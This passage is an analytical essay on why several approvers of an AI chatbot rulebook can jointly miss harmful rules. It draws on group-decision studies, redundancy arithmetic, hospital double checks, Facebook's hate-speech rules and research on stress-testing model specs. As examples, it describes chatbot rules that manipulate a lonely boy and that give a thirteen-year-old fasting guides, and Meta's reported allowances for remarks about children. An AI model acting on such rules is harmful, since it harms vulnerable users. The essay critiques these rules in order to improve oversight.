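| Everyone had all of it | 18 | 67% | 83% |
| Split, favoring one rival | 21 | 25% | 24% |
| Split, favoring one rival for half the group and the other rival for the rest | 17 | 21% | 12% |

Of the 38 groups with split information, 18% chose candidate A. Disagreement within a group didn't help, although Stasser and Titus had expected it to make members who favored different rivals examine the evidence more thoroughly. Of all 56 groups, 52 chose a candidate who had at least as much support as any other before the discussion.

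They explained this with two biases. People tend to bring up facts that support their current preference, and a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. For example, if each person who knows a fact has an independent 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all four members has a 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known to one member. The evidence in the 1985 experiment came from what members remembered. After the discussion, members of the groups with split information recalled more good points about the winner, most of which they had already read, but not significantly more of the bad points that colleagues could have told them.

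Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when members held different information than when everyone had all of it. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports two further results. Groups that pooled more of their members' unique information made better decisions, with a correlation of 0.56, which is large for this kind of research. The share of the discussion spent on unique information mattered less, with a correlation of 0.25. Mentioning each fact seems to matter more than discussing it at length.

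Conflicting goals are not the main cause. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which group members had the same preferences and earned money for good choices, yet the groups still picked the inferior option most of the time.

### From a meeting to a shared document

The people who approve a rulebook may never meet. If they don't, familiar facts can't crowd out less familiar ones in discussion, but the engineer also has no discussion in which to mention lonely readers. He would have to raise them in a margin comment, even though nobody asked him about them.

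Approvers may make the wrong decision even when the file contains all the facts. In an experiment by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, participants first received individual information about a hiring decision, then read the record of a discussion that contained all the facts. When their individual information had been misleading, most still missed the best candidate. In a second experiment, the researchers traced this failure to people's tendency to weigh new information in favor of the preference they already have. This is the closest parallel to an approver who forms an opinion of a draft and then reads the comments.

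Seeing other people's conclusions makes people less likely to find the right answer. Nicholson and colleagues describe a study by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which 61% of participants who didn't know the others' preferences found the right answer, compared with 28% of those who saw them. The preferences were invented, and seeing them lowered accuracy even when one of them was correct. An approver who opens a form with three signatures already on it is in a similar position, because a signature shows a colleague's conclusion without the reasons.

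The percentages don't carry over to companies. The experimenters designed these tasks so that the members' first impressions would be wrong, and most real decisions are probably not like that. The tasks also had a best answer, at least by the experimenters' definition. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that groups may overlook less if they believe their task has a demonstrably correct answer. Reviewers deciding what a chatbot should tell a lonely boy don't have that advantage.

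Nicholson and colleagues list measures that improved both the exchange of information and the decisions, including making it clearer which members know what. Everyone at the library knows whom to ask about copyright. The measure helps less with the engineer's fact about lonely readers, because his job title gives the others no reason to ask him about children.

### What a mixed group can add

The same experiments provide a good argument for involving several departments. Four lawyers would have less to pool because much of their professional knowledge would overlap. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They gave half of the information to every member and divided the rest among them. The groups talked more about what they all knew, but only the amount of unshared information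 they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. A mixed review is worth having because each department knows things the others don't, provided that the others hear about them.

Practitioners in the study by Deng, Yildirim and colleagues had found ways to work across roles. One product manager used regular team meetings to have the whole team examine the model's error rates in light of its actual uses. A data scientist in healthcare worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained fairness measures through real situations, and said it made data scientists more aware of how their model might harm people. When a designer scheduled another fairness workshop, a colleague asked whether they hadn't already gotten the answer last time. Much of this work was informal, and most employers ignored it in annual performance reviews.

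Another data scientist had repeatedly failed to get a fairness checklist adopted. The company already required every product team to complete a ten-question privacy assessment before launch, so a teammate suggested adding the fairness questions to that form. Nobody had to be persuaded to fill it out, and people from other teams began asking to work on fairness too. The data scientist doubted the arrangement could last without more resources from senior leaders.

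The library could similarly add a required question to its sign-off form, asking how the answer will affect the person who receives it. At least one reviewer would then have to write about the boy, but to write anything useful, that reviewer would still need to hear from the engineer about lonely readers, from the policy specialist about the children who log on in the evening, and from the lawyer about the conversations that nobody reads.

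## Why several approvals catch less than they appear to

The library's four reviewers missed the harm to the lonely boy because nobody's job covered it. Suppose the director asks all four to look for harm to the reader. If each misses a harmful rule 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. A fifth reviewer would lower it to about 0.2%.

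The miss rates for reviewers in this section are illustrative, because no AI company appears to have published how often its approvers overlook a harmful rule. Multiplying miss rates is standard. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) calculates that if one inspector catches 70% of faulty parts, two would catch 91% and three 97.3%. This only works if the inspectors are independent, and Cymek adds that people who duplicate each other's work rarely are. High-hazard industries still commonly use two-person checks and sign-offs, and may formally count them as safeguards when arguing that a plant is safe (Watson and Sides, 2018).

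### A shared source of error

In a common-cause failure, several checks fail together because they share a source of error. The design researcher Don Norman gives an example in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). The DC-10 airliner had three redundant hydraulic lines, but they all ran through one part of the fuselage, and an accident that destroyed that part cut all three.

A simple formula shows what this does to a review. Let p be the chance that one reviewer misses a harmful rule, and b the share of those misses that come from a source common to all reviewers. The chance that n reviewers all miss the rule is then roughly

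bp + ((1 − b)p)ⁿ

If p and b are both 0.3, the probability that all four reviewers miss the rule is 0.09 + 0.21⁴, or about 9%. The first term is the chance that the shared source misleads everyone, and the second is the chance that all the reviewers miss the rule for separate reasons.

| Reviewers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if 30% of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
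| 2 | 9% | 13.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 9.0% |

Adding reviewers cannot bring the total miss rate below 9%, because it doesn't reduce the misses that all reviewers share. More careful reading may not help much either. If all four reviewers halved the misses that were theirs alone, the total would only fall from 9.2% to 9.0%. Halving the shared misses would bring it to 4.7%.

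At the library, the shared source could be the product team's summary, which all four reviewers read first and which describes the example as comforting. It could also be the deadline, if everyone skims the same later pages the night before. The reviewers also share an employer, and if the director is known to want a warm chatbot, all four may hesitate to call an answer too warm. At Meta, senior leaders' decisions about romance, or habits formed in judging users' posts, could have influenced several departments at once, though no public record shows that they did. In the extreme case, no reviewer is responsible for a question, so b is 1 and the additional reviewers add no protection.

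It is hard to tell from a failure alone whether the reviewers shared a source of error. Norman cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, after more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. He suspects that each person checked less carefully because there were so many others. But if they all relied on the same drawing or the same test, they could all have missed the fault even if each had checked carefully.

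### Reviewers who count on one another

Simple arithmetic also supports Norman's explanation. Suppose two reviewers each trust the other to read closely, and so each misses 55% of harmful rules instead of 30%. Even if their misses are independent, both will miss about 30% of harmful rules (0.55²), the same share as one careful reviewer. Four reviewers would do no better than one careful reviewer if each missed 74%.

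*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) reports an experiment on whether people ease off in this way. Thirty-six participants ran a simulated chemical plant, doing three tasks at once. One task was to check an automated system's decisions against the raw data. Some participants believed that they alone were responsible for this check, while others believed that a partner at the next desk was doing it too and that only the team's result would count.

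Participants working alone completed 112 of 144 possible checks on average, and those with a partner completed 85. Counting every decision that at least one partner checked, pairs covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person working alone. Two people as diligent as the solo participants would have covered about 137 if they had chosen independently which decisions to check.

The automation never failed in this experiment, but Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments that measured how many failures people caught. Participants who shared the task and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than those working alone, and the pairs' combined performance was again no better than one person's. When participants sharing the task expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as well as people working alone, and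 the pairs' combined performance was better than one person's.

If two reviewers miss problems independently, a 25% drop in the share each one catches cancels the benefit of having the second only when a reviewer working alone would catch about 89% of the problems. If a lone reviewer would catch 70%, two who each did 25% worse would still catch 77% between them. The same amount of slacking therefore does less damage when the task is hard and one person misses a lot, which may well be true of reviewing a long rulebook.

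The task also differs from document review. The participants watched a machine for clear malfunctions, and both members of each pair had the same duties, whereas a lawyer and an engineer may each believe that nobody else can do their part. Approvers also sign by name, which could make them more careful. But even a lawyer who signs is closer to the participants who expected no feedback, unless somebody later checks which harmful examples she missed.

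### More guards, less security

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied similar reasoning to nuclear security after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when experts were urging Congress to add guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warned that more guards could increase the risks they were meant to reduce.

Sagan described three ways that adding safeguards could make a system less safe. An extra component can introduce a fault that defeats the whole system, as when a new guard is working for the attackers. Guards may also shirk because they expect colleagues to act. And people who believe a system has become safer may take more risks, which Sagan called overcompensation.

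To illustrate shirking, Sagan assumed that one guard is 75% effective and that each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, showed how much depends on that assumption. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replaced the subtraction with multiplication, so that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15%, or by 5%, of its current level. These rules give the following results for the whole force:

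| Guards | Minus 15 points each | Minus 15% each | Minus 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn found the multiplied versions more plausible, since many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently think that guards beyond the first handful still add some protection. He also argued that having more guards can make each one more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and they might stay if they had enough colleagues to win. A reviewer with a doubt may similarly find it easier to speak up if another reviewer shares it.

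Neither man had data on how guards' effectiveness changes with their number. On a panel at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, transcribed as *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan called the exchange "more theoretical" and recalled that it had made both of them aware of how little good empirical work there was on insider threats. They later collected cases in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, which cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. That figure supports the concern about disloyal guards, but it doesn't show that adding guards makes a site less secure overall.

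Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer. In the simulation, infiltration by insiders made security fall as the security force grew, and shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. Overcompensation did not by itself reverse the gains from a larger force, but it left the system more vulnerable to infiltration. The simulation assumes Sagan's hypotheses, so it can show what would follow if they were true, but not how strong the effects are at a real facility.

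The insider problem has no close counterpart in document review. A disloyal guard can open a gate, but a fifth reviewer who misses everything usually doesn't make the other four less effective. Shirking and overcompensation carry over more easily. The library's drafters might include a doubtful example because four departments still have to review it, even though they would have cut it if they had been the last to see it. If they did this often, more harmful examples would enter the review, and more could get through even if the reviewers caught the same share as before.

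### Signing after others have signed

Reviewers who all read carefully can also fail together if they sign one after another and can see who has already approved. Two papers independently explained why. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) showed that it can be rational to copy earlier decision makers, because they may know something useful, and that the group as a whole then does worse. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) named the effect an informational cascade, in which people who have seen what others did make the same choice regardless of their own information.

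At the library, the lawyer signs first, followed by the policy specialist, the engineer and the ethicist. In this example, we assume that a rule is as likely to be harmful as harmless, that each reviewer's private judgment is right 70% of the time in either case, and that their errors are independent. Reviewers see earlier signatures but not the reasons behind them, and any objection stops the rule. They consider approving a harmful rule as bad as blocking a harmless one. A reviewer who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows her own judgment.

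The lawyer has only her own judgment to go on, so her signature means she thought the rule was harmless. Since she is right 70% of the time, her approval multiplies the odds that the rule is harmless by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3.

If the policy specialist thinks the rule is harmful, his judgment multiplies the odds that it is harmless by 3/7. The two judgments cancel out, so he follows his own and objects. If he signs instead, he must also have thought the rule was harmless.

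The engineer sees two approvals but privately thinks the rule is harmful. For him, the odds that it is harmless are (7/3)² × 3/7, which is 7/3, or a 70% chance, so he approves it despite his doubt. He would also have approved it without any doubt, so the ethicist can't learn what he thought from his signature. Like him, she has only two informative approvals and her own judgment to go on, and she signs as well.

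A harmful rule passes all four reviewers whenever the lawyer and the policy specialist both misjudge it, which happens 0.3² of the time, or 9%. With independent decisions it would pass only 0.8% of the time. The record holds four signatures but only two opinions, and more reviewers at the end of the line would change nothing. (This figure matches the one for common-cause failure only because of the numbers chosen.)

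The 9% figure depends on the assumptions. If the policy specialist tosses a coin when the evidence is balanced, 19.5% of harmful rules pass. If reviewers always defer to earlier approvals in such cases, 30% pass, because the lawyer is in effect the only reviewer. It is also unrealistic to assume that a proposed rule is as likely to be harmful as harmless, since most are presumably harmless. If nine in ten were harmless, even the lawyer would rationally approve a rule she doubted, unless she considered approving a harmful rule much worse than blocking a harmless one. If she considered it nine times as bad, this would offset the lower odds of harm, and 9% of harmful rules would still pass.

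The engineer in this example noticed a possible problem but accepted the rule because he trusted his colleagues, so more time to read would not have changed his decision. He might have decided differently if he had seen their reasons. For example, if the lawyer had written that she checked only for copyright, he would have known that she had not checked how the rule affected the reader. However, observing others can also combine people's information efficiently, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) note in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, their review of three decades of research.

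Cascades are fragile because they rest on little evidence. Suppose a school counselor, whose judgment is also right 70% of the time, tells the library that the answer worries her. Her opinion and the engineer's doubt would balance the two informative approvals, so he would object. If a cascade produced some of Meta's approvals, that would help explain why the company disowned the passages about children so quickly once reporters asked about them. The public record doesn't show in what order Meta's staff signed, or whether they could see one another's approvals.

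The experiment closest to document review is a 1997 study by Conte and Jacobs, which Cymek summarizes in the 2024 paper. Participants checked a document for errors, either alone or after someone else. When a highly reliable person had already reviewed it, the second person spent less time on it and missed more errors. This did not happen when the first person was less reliable. The engineer in the cascade differs from these participants because he reads everything and then discounts his own conclusion, but in both cases the first approval makes the second a weaker check. Errors in a document are also easier to score than judgments about whether an answer will harm a child.

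### Double checks in hospitals

Some evidence comes from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook and colleagues had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

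Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. The nurses almost always complied, but only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. In 92.5% of cases, one nurse gave the other information that could influence her, such as what the dose should be. The researchers call this a primed check. The remaining 6.5% of doses had an incomplete check or none.

For these doses, double-checking was not significantly associated with errors. The estimated odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the uncertainty range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a modest benefit remains possible. Only 36 of the checks were independent, too few to learn much about whether independent checking works. Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes.

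For another 1,577 doses, the policy let nurses decide whether to double-check, and they double-checked 416. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those 416, and the errors that did occur were potentially less severe. Nurses may check more attentively when they have chosen to, or the nurses who chose to check may have been more careful to begin with. An observational study can't fully separate these explanations.

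The double checks required of nurses resemble a company's sign-off in that nearly everyone completes them but few are independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research, warns that a documented check need not have been independent or attentive. In a simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff performed a median of only one of the seven steps in a double check. An approver who starts with the product team's summary is making a primed check. The summary may influence the approver more than priming influences a nurse, because a nurse can compare a dose with a prescription, while the approver has no correct answer to consult.

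Other studies found some benefit. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison in which nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The researchers who ran it doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found the overall evidence insufficient, partly because most studies comparing the two methods had not defined or examined the independence of the double checks.

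### When a second reader helps

The clearest evidence that a second check helps comes from Cymek's 2024 experiments. Participants searched 320 images resembling mammograms for a hidden letter E, which appeared only 36 times. In one experiment, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked. People working alone found 40% of the letters, and pairs found 71%, slightly more than two independent people would be expected to find. Neither member of the pair showed any sign of reduced effort.

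In the other experiment, second inspectors saw scripted marks that they believed came from their partner. The marks were correct until the last quarter of the task, when they stopped appearing. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, first inspectors 8.9, and people working alone 7.6. The difference between second inspectors and people working alone was not statistically significant. In the last quarter, pairs found 67% of the letters, and people working alone found 36%.

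These participants had only one task, and most missed more than half of the letters when they worked alone, so a second person had many left to find. An earlier study by Cymek and Manzey gave participants several tasks at once and found that second inspectors put in much less effort when they saw a reliable partner's results. Even then, the pairs caught more defects than individuals. This gives companies a reason to keep several reviewers and, where possible, to have them read independently.

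Pairs in the first of the 2024 experiments also raised more false alarms than individuals, an average of 3.0 compared with 1.6. False alarms could be a much bigger problem in document review. If four independent reviewers each judge a harmless rule correctly 70% of the time, all four approve it only 24% of the time (0.7⁴). A company that let any objection stop a rule would then block about three in four harmless rules. It therefore needs some way to settle objections, and whoever settles them can also dismiss valid ones.

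## How harmful examples get through a long rulebook

A 30% miss rate for harmful rules assumes that the reviewer reads every rule. An approver given a rulebook of more than 200 pages may well read the principles, look through some of the examples, trust that the rest are similar, and sign off on the whole document.

### What approval of a principle leaves open

The library's drafters could have swapped the labels on the answers about the dog without contradicting their principle or their rule. Each such edge case doubles the number of rulebooks that fit the same principles. Ten of them allow 1,024 different sets of labels. Someone who has approved only the principles has not chosen among those sets.

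Graders may trust a harmful example over the principle of helping readers because the example is more specific. An approver might say she never agreed to anything harmful, since a harmful example would violate that principle. This may excuse her, but it doesn't remove the example from the rulebook that graders use.

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, measured how much a short statement leaves undecided. They work on AI security at Cisco, where they write definitions of harmful content that AI models use to label conversations. Their full definition of harassment runs to more than 300 lines of decision rules, exclusions and worked examples, and they derived a one-paragraph version from it. When GPT-5.4 labeled 392 test conversations under each version, the labels for harassment and nonviolent crime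 differed substantially. For hate speech, a narrower category, all the definitions they compared gave nearly the same results. A short principle may therefore settle most cases when its subject is narrow, but "help readers enjoy books" covers a broad subject.

Before Cisco wrote its full definition of harassment, its rules on the subject existed in three places: a two-paragraph public description, a workbook of edge-case rulings that the labeling team maintained, and a prompt in the software. The three contradicted one another on questions such as whether criticism of a public figure's work counts as harassment. Someone who had approved the public description would not have known what the workbook allowed.

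*Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that when principles conflict or leave a case open, the people and training methods that rank a model's answers have considerable discretion. Worked examples shift some of that discretion to whoever writes the examples.

### How much an approver would have to read

Suppose a rulebook has N examples, of which k are harmful, and an approver reads n of them at random. The chance that she reads at least one harmful example is

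1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain no harmful example.

If a rulebook contains 500 examples and three are harmful, an approver who reads 50 at random has a 27% chance of reading at least one of the three. These numbers are illustrative, since Meta has not published how many examples its standards contain.

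| Examples read, out of 500 | Chance of reading at least one of the three | Chance of reading all three |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 49% | 0.8% |
| 250 | 88% | 12% |
| 316 | 95% | 25% |
| 492 | almost 100% | 95% |

To have a 95% chance of reading at least one harmful example, she must read 316 examples, or about 63% of the rulebook. Even then, the chance that she has read all three harmful ones is only one in four. Finding one may be enough if it worries her so much that she reads the rest of the rulebook. Otherwise the drafters correct that example and the others stay in.

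If a reviewer misses the harm in 30% of the harmful examples she reads, her chance of catching at least one in a sample of 50 falls from 27% to about 20%.

If four approvers each read 50 examples chosen at random, there is a 72% chance that at least one of them reads a harmful one. If all four read the same 50, the chance stays at 27%, and if those are the first 50 in the document, nobody reads a harmful example on page 140. They could cover the whole rulebook by dividing it and reading 125 examples each, but then each example would have only one reader, who might lack the relevant expertise, such as a lawyer assigned the chapter on children.

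Approvers don't read at random. If all three harmful examples are among 60 that concern minors, an approver who reads 50 of those 60 has a better than 99% chance of reading at least one, compared with 27% when she read 50 at random. But this works only if she knows where to look, and the answer in which the chatbot tells a lonely boy that it will miss him could easily be in a chapter on friendly tone.

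### A harmful answer beside a worse one

Rulebooks often show an acceptable answer next to an unacceptable one, and this layout may affect what an approver judges.

In one of the library's examples, a thirteen-year-old asks about losing weight fast and receives a list of fasting guides with no warning. If the drafters paired this with an unacceptable answer in which the chatbot plans a diet of 500 calories a day and explains how to hide it from her parents, the list would look restrained. An approver could truthfully say that the drafters marked the better answer as acceptable, without asking whether a thirteen-year-old should get either one.

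Meta's standards paired acceptable responses with unacceptable ones. Global News reports that when a user asked for an image of a man disemboweling a woman, the assistant could show him threatening her with a chainsaw but not attacking her with it. For a request for a topless picture of Taylor Swift, the acceptable image showed her holding an enormous fish, and the unacceptable one presumably showed her topless. The fish picture would look harmless by itself, but the chainsaw picture looks moderate mainly because it appears next to a more violent one.

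A rule that sets a limit can also lead reviewers to debate how much of a behavior to allow instead of whether to allow it at all. Meta's rules permitted some descriptions of a child's attractiveness and prohibited more explicit ones. A team that debates which of these compliments are too explicit has already assumed that a chatbot may give a child some of them.

The comparison can favor a harmful answer even when the rejected answer is more cautious. In one of OpenAI's published pairs, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. In the compliant answer, the assistant provides the plan, and in the violation, it first asks the user to consider the ethics of the business. OpenAI has a reasonable case, since the business is legal and the user didn't ask for a lecture. But at the library, the same layout made a manipulative answer look kind by pairing it with an honest answer that sounded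 cold.

These claims about how approvers read are inferred from how the pages are arranged. No one appears to have run an experiment on people who approve AI behavior rules. Pairing acceptable answers with unacceptable ones could also make approvers more critical, because the pairs show exactly what the drafters would and wouldn't allow. Researchers could test this by giving one group of reviewers only the acceptable answers and another group the full pairs, then comparing how many objections each group raised.

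### Facebook's forum and the rule on Black children

A better documented precedent is the set of rules for what users may post on Facebook, as Meta was called until 2021. In 2008, the rules filled one page, which ended with an instruction to take down anything else that made the reviewer uncomfortable. Dave Willner, who joined the content team that year, described the page to Angwin and Grassegger (2017) for their ProPublica investigation, *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech*. By the time he left in 2013, he had overseen the writing of a 15,000-word rulebook.

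Several Facebook departments discussed changes to the rules together. According to Talbot and Bourassa, Monika Bickert, then head of global policy management, told a Harvard audience in September 2017 that the company held a "mini 'legislative session'" every two weeks with legal, engineering and public policy staff. When Bickert let a few reporters attend in April 2018, close to 30 employees were there (Fortune, 2018).

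The first minutes Facebook published, in *Content Standards Forum* (2018), show a fairly careful procedure. The policy team announced a topic, consulted colleagues and outside experts, and later returned with several options and a recommendation. At the November 2018 meeting, it recommended extending the spam rules to manipulation without a commercial motive. It presented arguments for and against the change, including the risk that spam would become a catch-all category. When someone asked about an automated filter that had disabled Indian journalists' accounts, the team conceded that its standard filters did not fit how people in India used the platform.

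At the end of the discussion, the team said it would consider the recommendation passed unless anyone objected. Participants approved only a general direction, because the precise wording and enforcement guidelines did not exist yet. Smaller working groups were to write these afterward, which meant deciding how the recommendation would apply in particular cases. The listed next steps do not include bringing the finished text back to the forum.

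Facebook's rules protected white men from hate speech but not female drivers or Black children. This notorious result appeared in a quiz question on a training slide that Angwin and Grassegger obtained.

Facebook deleted slurs, calls for violence and similar attacks only if they targeted people by a protected characteristic. Its list included race, sex, religion and national origin, but not age or occupation. Facebook protected a group described by two characteristics only if both were on the list. It therefore protected "white men", a group described by race and sex, but not "black children", a group described by race and age.

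Adding any unlisted trait to a description therefore removed the protection. The rules banned attacks on Black people but allowed attacks on Black children and, by the same logic, on Black adults, although the two groups together include all Black people. Facebook left up a US congressman's call to kill "radicalized" Muslims because the adjective made them an unprotected subset, but it deleted a Black Lives Matter activist's post saying that all white people are racist.

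Each premise had a plausible reason. Facebook wanted one standard for all races and sexes, and Bickert defended the policies as an attempt to be consistent across a global community, while admitting that they did not always produce perfect outcomes. A person familiar with the decision said that Facebook left subsets unprotected because groups such as "female drivers" did not seem especially sensitive. If so, the people who set the rule had a fairly harmless example in mind. Approvers who saw only the two premises and that example would have had little reason to object.

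But whoever wrote Facebook's quiz question about Black children saw what the rule meant for them and taught that result as correct. In the terms used for the library's fasting example, that person accepted the harm. Angwin and Grassegger do not report whether the forum discussed the quiz slide or the rule on subsets, so the approvers may never have seen either.

After the investigation appeared, Facebook added age to its list, which gave Black children the same protection as white men. This corrected the example that had caused the scandal, but Facebook kept the premise about subsets that had produced it. According to ProPublica's *Facebook’s Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules*, attacks on poor children, beautiful women or Indian taxi drivers were still acceptable.

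ProPublica also asked Facebook about 49 decisions on individual posts. Facebook admitted mistakes in 22, which were failures to apply the rules. The 19 it defended are better evidence about the rules themselves. In one, Facebook had left up a photograph that mocked a Black man with racist stereotypes, because the post contained no specific attack on a protected group.

In January 2019, the forum discussed the other part of the policy, equal treatment of all groups. Slides from Facebook (2019) cited the company's own research, in which people considered "boys are gross" less severe than "the trans community is gross." Both sentences violated the rules. The proposal was about whether to treat gender differently from other protected characteristics.

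Another of Facebook's 2017 rules gave migrants partial protection. Users could degrade them but not dehumanize them, so a post could call migrants "filthy" but not "filth." Meta's chatbot standards later drew nearly the same distinction for what its own software could write about race. The similarity fits the suggestion that reviewers carried over habits from judging users' posts, but doesn't prove it.

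### Testing rulebooks by machine

AI models can work through far more cases than an approver can, and researchers have begun to use them to look for flaws in behavior rules. The largest test so far seems to be by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, an AI model wrote a user request that forced a choice between the two values, along with variants in which the user already favored one of them. One request was for an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson.

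This produced more than 410,000 usable scenarios. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them, and another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposed to a value) to 6 (strongly in favor of it). The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores on whichever of the two values divided the models more. In a varied subset of 300,000 scenarios, at least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

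Those 70,000 scenarios are not a count of flaws in the rulebooks, because the models came from four companies with different rules and could disagree even if every rulebook were clear. The researchers also designed the requests to create conflict, so the share doesn't measure how often ordinary users run into it.

Zhang and colleagues tested five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, with three AI judges deciding by majority vote whether each answer complied. All five models broke the Spec in the same scenario 1.1% of the time when scenarios were chosen at random, but 5.1% of the time in scenarios where the models disagreed strongly. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies them. For example, some requests could serve either legitimate research or someone planning harm. A model that helps may break a safety rule, and one that refuses may violate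 the principle of assuming good intentions.

In the remaining 95% of the high-disagreement scenarios, at least one answer passed, so it was possible to comply. In about 18%, all five passed, which suggests that the Spec permitted noticeably different answers. For example, when a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defense, all the models refused but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself, and the judges rated every answer as compliant.

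The judges also disagreed with one another, with any two reaching the same verdict between 68% and 77% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent with religious objections asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. One judge found no false statements in it, while another considered the omissions a violation of factual accuracy. Such a dispute shows more directly than the models' behavior where the wording of the rules is open to interpretation, because both judges read the same text.

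Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, argue that disagreement between models "can err in both directions." Models may behave differently because of their training even though the rules are clear. They may also all resolve a real contradiction in the same way, so nobody notices it. Five models from one company are especially likely to do this.

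They instead checked the text. They divided the August 2026 version of the Model Spec into 405 rules, which form more than 80,000 possible pairs, and grouped related rules that had the same authority level. An AI model then searched each group for conflicts. To report a conflict, the model had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules applied and show that no exception, example or other accompanying context resolved it. The search cost about $56 and produced 13 candidates, of which two human reviewers confirmed five.

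In one confirmed conflict, a developer's software needs only a translation of the sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand." Under one rule the model should translate it without comment, and under another it should point out the false premise. In a second, more doubtful case, a mother describes conduct that endangers her child and asks the chatbot to tell her she isn't a bad mom. One rule permits polite reassurance and another forbids flattery, but the model can follow both by withholding the reassurance. Xie and colleagues reported all five cases to OpenAI, whose staff responded positively and began internal discussions.

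Apparent conflicts are much more common than real ones. When Xie and colleagues stopped requiring the model to justify each report, it listed 221 conflicts, of which the reviewers confirmed three. Exceptions, examples or authority levels resolved most of the others. When the researchers simply gave a model the whole Spec and asked for contradictions, none of those it reported was real.

Five conflicts among 405 rules is few, though the search may have missed others. This small number is consistent with the tens of thousands of scenarios in the earlier study, since one unclear pair of rules can affect a great many conversations.

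Neither test checks for harm. A harmful ruling can be clear and consistent with everything around it. If all the library's models learned to send fasting guides to thirteen-year-olds, they would agree with one another, and a test for disagreement would find nothing. Checking the text can also miss harmful examples because Xie and colleagues use worked examples as context to help resolve conflicts, and do not check them as rules. If a harmful example contradicted a principle, their method might treat the example as an exception that resolves the conflict.

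### Why companies write examples anyway

Removing the examples would make a rulebook much easier to approve, but graders and models would then apply it less consistently. OpenAI considers "be honest" a good value but not a complete decision procedure, and compares its examples to the rulings that courts need in addition to a constitution. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) found that even a capable model graded more accurately when they added a short note to each prompt explaining what compliance meant in that case. The grader already had the entire Model Spec, which in theory should be enough.

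Berlin and Swanda provide the strongest figures for this view. They had six AI models label real ChatGPT conversations, using either their one-paragraph definitions or their full ones. With the one-paragraph definitions, pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 conversations, depending on the models and the category. With the full definitions, the most capable models disagreed on fewer than 3 of every 1,000. In the best case, disagreement fell by a factor of 57. Much of the improvement came from explicit rulings on edge cases, such as hostile fiction with no real target.

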